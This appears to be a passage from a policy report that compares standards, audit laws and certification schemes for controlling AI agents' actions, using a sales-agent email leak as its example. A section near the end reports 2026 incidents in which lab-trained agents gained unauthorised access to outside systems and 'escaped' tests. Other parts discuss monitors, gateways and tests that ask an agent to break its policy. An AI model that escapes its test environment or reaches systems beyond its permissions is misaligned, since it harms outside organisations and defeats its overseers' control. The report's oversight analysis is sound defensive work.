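Of the ten subjects in the Commission's request, only quality management seems to have a finished European standard, EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital rules, lists the standard as adopted on 12 July and in force from 14 October. "In force" is a confusing term here because the standard is voluntary, and the presumption of conformity depends on its citation in the Official Journal.

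In May, CEN-CENELEC sent *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) to national members for enquiry. The logging part matters most for receipts, because the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, according to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

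CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. A draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote, under a decision that *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. CEN and CENELEC then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. So if a national body points out that the oversight draft lets a company hide the data behind a ranking, the first published standard could still contain that gap.

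The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. Others had already questioned how open the process was. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had pressed the Commission on the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and on the mix of experts in JTC 21.

ETSI, the third European standards body, already has a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223. It covers an AI system from design to retirement and sets duties for the organisations that run systems as well as those that build them. They must give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and log its actions. These rules suit the sales agent well, but the standard deals with AI in general and doesn't require a check before each action. Following it also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the Commission cites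 the standard.

### Audits in Illinois and California

American states have begun to regulate audits without writing technical standards for them. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the act the first US law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers.

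The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

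The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which concern how to conduct an audit, not how to control an agent. But a private specification can gain legal force indirectly. Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it incorporates national, international and industry standards. If a developer promised in its framework to run its internal coding agents only behind AARM Core systems, the auditor would have to report any material deviation. The developer could later drop the promise but would have to publish a justification.

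California passed two laws in September. Under the first, a state agency will set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An earlier version would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards for AI systems, according to the California State Assembly. The final law only requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards, and no company has to hire a verifier.

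SB 813 could still matter in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This applies to using a system as well as developing one. After a leak of the customer table, the company could present a clean audit in its defence, and the customers could present one that had identified the risk.

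The second California law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, regulates the auditors. From 2029, they must register before selling audits of the AI controls that companies need in order to comply with state law. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, and list those they use. The law gives ISO and NIST as examples of bodies that publish such standards, which could make NIST's voluntary guidance more influential. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably count as widely recognised, but AARM might not, because it has so few Conformant products.

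AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating controls they materially designed. AIUC both helps companies close gaps and tests those companies, so it would have to separate the two jobs to sell audits under this law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Among other things, the controls should ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry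 Leaders* (2026).

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them. But the question is fair, because a signatory could hire an unaccredited evaluator and still claim to have kept its promise.

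| Measure | Does it name a technical standard? | Does it reach a company that only uses agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No |
| California SB 813 | No, but the state must consider existing ones | If it chooses an audit, or in a lawsuit over harm |
| California AB 1405 | No, though it mentions ISO and NIST as publishers | Indirectly, if it needs an audit to comply with state law |
| White House accord | No, the signatories will develop their own | No |

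### Is the slow route worth it?

AARM had its first Conformant products within three months of Errico's paper. If a proposal entered ISO's 36-month track in January 2027, the standard would be published around January 2030, and MCP's maintainers could change the protocol several times before then. A standard that specified today's tool-call format would probably be out of date when it was published.

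The formal route is slow, but it gives people outside the industry a better chance to be heard. A national body can oppose a draft even if every vendor supports it. With AARM, vendors can join the group that both writes the standard and approves products against it. But many of the experts who write ISO and European drafts also work for companies, and Europe's fast procedure drops one of the votes that justify the slower process.

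Formal standards are better suited to rules that should outlast particular products, such as a rule that a denied action must have no effect outside the agent. Industry groups can maintain the tests, which have to change as attacks change. This division is especially useful under the European presumption of conformity, because companies need legal requirements that stay stable for longer than one software release.

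JTC 1 also lets approved outside organisations submit a finished public specification straight to the enquiry vote, skipping ISO's drafting stages. The Linux Foundation has used this route for software standards through its Joint Development Foundation, so MCP could plausibly use it too. AARM would first have to settle whether it bans fail-open settings.

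## How the initiatives compare in aims, coverage and governance

Even if it became an ISO standard, AARM would cover only the product that checks an agent's actions. The company behind the sales agent would still need other documents to cover credentials, protocols and its own management.

| Initiative | What it governs | What it produces | Who decides | Who pays or supplies the people | Who checks | What follows from failure |
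|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARM | A product that checks actions | Specification, label | Working group at the Cloud Security Alliance | CSAI Foundation's funders; volunteers | The same working group | No Conformant label |
| ATF | An agent inside one organisation | Rules for staged autonomy | Woodruff leads; the Alliance is steward | CSAI Foundation's funders; volunteers | The organisation itself | The agent stays at its level or drops |
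| STAR for AI | An organisation | Control list, public registry | The Alliance | The Alliance and applicants | At Level 2, an ISO auditor and grading software | No Level 2 entry |
| AIUC-1 | An agent | Standard, tests, certificate | AIUC | Investors and applicants | AIUC's testers and an audit firm | No certificate |
| NIST | Mostly organisations | Guidance, evaluations | NIST | US government | Nobody, unless a buyer or court does | No direct penalty |
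| MCP | A protocol | Specification, SDKs, tests | MCP's maintainers | Agentic AI Foundation's members; maintainers' employers | SDK Working Group, using public tests | The SDK drops a tier |
| IETF | Credentials and protocols | RFCs | Working groups, then the IESG | Participants' employers | The other party, in use | The other party may reject the token |
| OpenID Foundation | Logins, permission requests, revocation notices | Specifications | Members, by vote | Members and contributors | The other party, in use | Systems may not connect |
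| W3C | Web technology | Web standards | Groups, then members | Member organisations | The other party, in use | Systems may not connect |
| OWASP | Threats | Ranked lists, scoring method | Volunteers and reviewers | Sponsors and volunteers | Nobody | Nothing |
| CoSAI | System design | Guidance papers | Governing board and steering committee | Sponsors | Nobody | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Management standard | National bodies | National bodies and experts' employers | Accredited certifiers | No certificate |
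| European AI standards | A high-risk system | Harmonised standards | National members of CEN and CENELEC | National bodies and experts' employers | Regulators | The provider must prove compliance another way |

The initiatives in the table with the most serious consequences for failure are the least specific to the email. A provider that ignores a cited European standard takes on a legal burden, but those standards cover high-risk systems in general. AARM covers the email directly, but a vendor that fails its review loses only a label.

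Even together, the certificates also don't make an agent safe. Suppose the company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, buys an AIUC-1 agent, puts it behind a Conformant gateway and connects everything with a Tier 1 SDK. If nobody has written a rule about outside recipients, the stranger still gets the report. Only the company knows who is on its leadership team, so no outside body could write the whole policy. But a specification could require a safe default, such as holding any email to an outside address after the agent has read customer data.

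AIUC-1 is the only scheme in the table whose certificate depends on outside testers regularly attacking the agent. AARM has more detailed rules for stopping an action. A buyer would learn more from having AIUC's testers attack an AARM gateway than from the two labels separately.

### The sales report, step by step

| Step | What applies | Conflict or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for the report | OAuth and OpenID standards for her login | MCP has no standard field that carries her request onward |
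| The agent finds a mail tool | The ARD proposal | Other groups are working on discovery too |
| The agent gets a token | OAuth token exchange; AIMS | Two places for the agent's name |
| It queries the database | MCP for the call, AARM for the check | Little conflict |
| The model writes the summary | AARM's label on the whole session | No way to follow a confidential fact through the model |
| The mail agent takes over | A2A for the handover; nested actors in the token | The first agent's history stays behind |
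| A gateway judges the email | AARM; AuthZEN; OWASP's Agent Control Standard | AARM has five decisions, AuthZEN has two |
| Alice approves | AARM; MCP; the proposed OAuth challenge | Three ways to ask her |
| The system records the email | AARM; ISO/IEC 24970 and the European logging standard, both unfinished | No shared file format |
| A partner firm uses the figures | Identity chaining for access | No agreed way to exchange receipts |
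| The company closes Alice's account | Token expiry; revocation notices | No rule for the whole chain |

The Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) draft fills a gap in existing standards without replacing them. According to AI Central's *The Agentic Yellow Pages*, eleven companies published it on 17 June because MCP and A2A both assume that an agent already knows where its tools are. Developers had worked around this by giving the model every tool description at once, which works poorly with more than a few dozen tools. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* describes a registry that finds the tool and passes on data for verifying its publisher. The agent then connects through the tool's own protocol.

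Approval is messier because several components can ask for it. The mail tool can ask Alice to confirm through MCP, the gateway can ask through STEP_UP, and the authorization server could ask again under the OAuth proposal. She might get three prompts for one email, and each extra prompt makes her less likely to read any of them. She might also get none, if each developer assumes that someone else's component asks. A rule for when one component may accept an approval collected by another would help with both problems.

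Receipts are hardest to use when the email leaves the company. AARM requires public keys for checking signatures, but R5 doesn't specify how a partner firm should find the right key. The receipt may also contain the email's body and the session's history, which the company won't want to share, so the partner needs a shorter version that still carries a valid signature. Errico lists "federated receipt verification" as a direction for research and calls audit trails across agents unsolved.

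Revocation gets slower with every handover. Suppose the sales agent gets a five-minute token just before the company closes Alice's account. Just before the token expires, the sales agent exchanges it for a new five-minute token for the mail agent, which later does the same for a third agent. If each authorization server checks only the token it receives, the third agent can act for Alice until about 15 minutes after her account closes. With one-hour tokens, the delay is about three hours. A server can prevent this by checking her account at each exchange, but a partner's server may not have access to it. Revocation notices would help if every server in the chain subscribed to them.

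The sales report is a fairly easy case because most of the work happens inside one company. According to a Linux Foundation article on agent payments, a shopping agent may deal with merchants, payment systems, risk systems and other agents. The same gaps therefore appear between many more organisations.

### Duplication and gaps

Flanagan sees less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than outsiders might expect, and gives examples from within the IETF of how narrowly groups can divide a subject. The AI Preferences group is defining how publishers can state whether AI systems may use their content. It leaves authenticating automated visitors to Web Bot Auth, and doesn't try to determine whether AI systems have respected publishers' wishes. Green (2026) likewise concludes in *AI Agent Standards* that most of the new protocols solve different problems at different layers.

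The fear of fragmentation is mostly about competition within individual parts of the subject. Errico worries about proprietary designs that can't work together, and the OAuth group is dealing with a large number of drafts on agents. Both observations are compatible with Flanagan's, because two organisations can divide the subject neatly even while dozens of authors compete over one part of it. In the sales example, the competing rules are concentrated in approval, policy decisions and records.

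Dividing the work neatly between standards bodies can also leave gaps. For example, revocation across a chain involves both tokens, which the IETF defines, and notices, which the OpenID Foundation defines, so each body could reasonably expect the other to handle it. Someone has to look for such gaps deliberately, and in March Gandon (2026), in *Standards landscape and liaisons activities*, gave a W3C group the task of identifying missing specifications and coordinating with the IETF, ISO, the Linux Foundation and others. This is a sensible first step, but a limited one, because the task description is only two sentences long.

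There is some rivalry over who hosts the discussion. Le Hegaret (2026), the W3C's vice-president for technical strategy, argues in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* that the W3C needs to position itself as the venue where AI and web stakeholders discuss agents. That view is expected given his role, but it has some merit, because a small company that can send an engineer to only one venue can't follow five.

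### Vendors as authors, funders and judges

Vendors have influence in every one of these bodies, and each body limits it differently.

| Initiative | Vendors' main route to influence | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AARM | They can join the group that reviews claims | A promise to decide in the open; an open licence |
| ATF | Its lead's firm sells implementation and certification | An open licence |
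| STAR for AI | Applicants supply the answers; companies fund the Alliance | Accredited certifiers; a public registry |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC writes, tests, certifies and sells insurance | An outside audit firm; any losses that AIUC bears |
| NIST | Companies and trade associations submit many of the comments | A public agency with no product to sell |
| MCP | Two Anthropic employees hold a veto | Public reasoning; tests that anyone can rerun |
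| IETF | Employers can pay for engineers' time | Chairs must deal with serious objections |
| OpenID Foundation | Members vote | Public review before the vote |
| W3C | Companies are members | Members' review; written reasons in some disputes |
| OWASP and CoSAI | Sponsors pay, and in CoSAI they also govern | Open contributions at OWASP; some non-sponsor seats at CoSAI |
| ISO and the European bodies | Company experts write many of the drafts | National bodies vote |

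National votes are a weaker protection than they appear. *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), by the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes committees that are open in principle but consist overwhelmingly of company representatives, with civil society "barely there". Taking part requires time and technical skill that few public-interest groups can spare. WITNESS, which joined through the British national body in March, works on labels for AI-generated media. The same European committee writes the standards on human oversight and logging, and someone on it should represent the salesperson whom an agent ranks.

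A W3C council must explain its decisions. Robertson (2026), in *A W3C council must give reasons*, contrasts this with the WHATWG, which maintains the HTML standard and whose Steering Group must decide but doesn't have to give a reason. AARM's working group would gain credibility by adopting the W3C's rule for its own conformance decisions. Written reasons would help a rejected vendor, which could compare its case with an accepted competitor's.

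Openness alone helps outsiders less than its supporters hope. Flanagan (2026) points out in *Standards Transparency* that a body can publish every document and still leave outsiders unable to tell which ones matter or where the active discussion is. For example, a buyer who wants to know what the AARM label requires can find its paper, website and GitHub documentation, but the three conflict.

Nottingham, a veteran of web standards, is more optimistic about the older bodies, the IETF and the W3C. He accepts that companies use standards strategically and sometimes behave badly, but says that the culture and processes of these bodies strongly favour cooperation. He traces that culture to the internet's origins in non-commercial research. If he is right, newer groups will need years to develop a similar culture, even if they copy the rules.

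A vendor can also change a standard without winning a vote. In *The S in interoperability*, Braun gives the example of Subresource Integrity, a W3C standard he co-edited. It lets a web page check that a script from another site matches an expected fingerprint. The examples in the 2015 text wrote the fingerprint in one format, but one browser also accepted a second. Websites came to depend on this, and some broke in Firefox, which was stricter. About ten years later, the editors changed the standard to allow both formats. Braun blames this partly on the market dominance of certain browsers. The same could happen to receipts. If the most popular gateway leaves out Alice's name and auditors get used to it, a later version of AARM might make the name optional everywhere.

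AARM's texts give mixed evidence on whether vendor influence weakens the requirements. The website's version is looser than the paper on receipts, identity and failing open, which helps vendors, but it is stricter on log formats and intent. If vendors had captured the standard, the differences should favor them more consistently. Braun also thinks standards work best when people develop the text and the software together, and vendors can contribute to that in a way outsiders can't.

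Separating the people who write the rules from the people who judge compliance is the better protection. Armilla, an AI insurer, argues that evidence is more credible when it rests on specifications from a neutral and independently governed process, and that proprietary frameworks are less likely to provide a common basis for the market. Armilla has an interest in this conclusion because its competitor AIUC has a proprietary framework, but it is probably still right about incentives. Where separation isn't practical, a test that anyone can rerun is the next best option, because it makes the judge's motives less important.

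### Is it too early?

Errico published AARM before the market settled because he expected vendors to build incompatible products and customers to get stuck with them. Once a company has three years of receipts in one supplier's format, switching is expensive. Resilient Cyber, the newsletter of AARM's co-chair Hughes, adds that the industry has spent two years on threat lists and principles without specifying what an enforcement system must do.

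The precedents are less helpful to AARM than Errico suggests. His April post cites SIEM, software that collects and analyses security events. By his account, the research firm Gartner named the category in 2005 by combining two existing capabilities. That supports writing down what products already do, but it doesn't show that anyone can specify a good way to measure intent before one exists. His paper also cites zero trust, which is a set of principles, not a specification.

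The best argument for waiting is that the ways agents connect to services are changing quickly. Le Hegaret writes that a year ago the common expectation was that agents would bypass the browser and use MCP servers and other programming interfaces. Now every major AI platform offers a browser or a way for agents to control one, and he thinks MCP is unlikely ever to reach as many services as there are websites. MCP has also changed, dropping its session IDs five months after Errico published a design that depends on a session's history.

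If the sales agent sends the report through a webmail page, its last action is a click. Errico is right that actions remain a stable place for a check, since the agent still has to click to send the report. But a record of the click's screen position doesn't include the recipient, so the checker couldn't apply a rule about outside addresses unless it could also read the page.

Some traffic figures suggest there is still time to get this right. Le Hegaret cites HUMAN Security's finding that 79% of agent visits in June were to product and search pages and only 2.3% to checkout and payment pages. Agents on that company's network therefore mostly browsed, and seldom reached the point where a mistake costs money. However, Cloudflare reported that daily requests from agents had grown by more than 1,700% in a year. Both companies measure only their own networks, and neither figure covers agents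 that send email inside a company.

The case for waiting is strong only for some requirements. A standard can already require that a denied email is not sent and that a receipt names the person behind the request. It is too early to fix a formula for drift, and AARM sensibly leaves the method to vendors. Errors in an early standard can last, as Braun's ten-year-old ambiguity did, which is a good reason to keep the first version short.

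### The laboratories' own incidents

In several incidents in 2026, agents that AI laboratories were training or evaluating gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Downwind AI Escapes* (2026) compares these incidents to industrial accidents.

Most of the standards in the table apply to such settings only indirectly. AARM's label is for products in production, and an AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent system that a company has submitted. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that makes AI, including laboratories, but lets each organisation choose its own safeguards. The October practices from NIST and its partners fit best, but they are voluntary. The Alliance plans to try its Catastrophic Risk Annex at laboratories in the first half of 2027, and the Illinois audits start in 2028.

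The techniques would carry over more easily than the labels. A laboratory could put the same kind of gateway around a test as a company puts around its sales agent, but it would need different rules. In a security evaluation, attacking a computer may be what the evaluator asked for, so comparing the action with the request won't help much. The gateway needs to check whether the computer belongs to the test. A fixed list of permitted destinations, enforced outside the agent, does that better than a judgement about intent.

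A harder problem is that certification relies on pressure from customers. If buyers insist on a Conformant gateway, vendors have a reason to build one. But an outside organisation that a laboratory's agent breaks into isn't the laboratory's customer, so it can't insist on certification. Identity standards such as Web Bot Auth don't give it much protection either, because they help it recognise agents that identify themselves, and an agent that has escaped its test may not do so.

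Deploying companies create the same problem on a smaller scale. The people in the customer table didn't choose the sales agent, but they bear much of the harm if it leaks their details. Enforceable duties on the operator would protect both groups better than another label for buyers.

### Does conformance reduce harm?

AARM's supporters mostly offer evidence of adoption. Errico calls the community of builders the "strongest signal" that the specification is solving a real problem. The number of builders shows that companies expect to sell such products, which is some evidence of demand, but it doesn't measure how many harmful emails the products stop. None of the four contributions Errico lists for his paper is a trial. Airia announced its conformance without giving figures on incidents or blocked attacks.

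Experiments on the underlying mechanism are more encouraging. In research that Hughes cites, a monitor cut policy violations by a factor of about seven, and Arbiter-K blocked something in far more runs than an agent's built-in policies did. But neither experiment compares a product that has passed a conformance review with one that hasn't, so they don't show how much the review itself adds, if anything.

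More generally, conformance does not necessarily bring security. Braun warns that specifications can create a shared understanding of normal use "but not necessarily in adversarial settings". Conformance tests usually check anticipated behaviour, while an attacker looks for cases where two programs interpret the same message differently. A gateway and a mail server could each pass their own tests and still interpret an oddly written address as referring to different recipients.

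AARM's working group could produce better evidence fairly soon. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, its members help shape benchmarks as well as requirements, so they could run the same attacks against labelled and unlabelled gateways and publish every result. In the meantime, a buyer can run a simple test in an afternoon by setting up a mailbox outside the company, forbidding the agent to email it, and asking the agent to do so anyway. The buyer should then repeat the test with the policy engine switched off.
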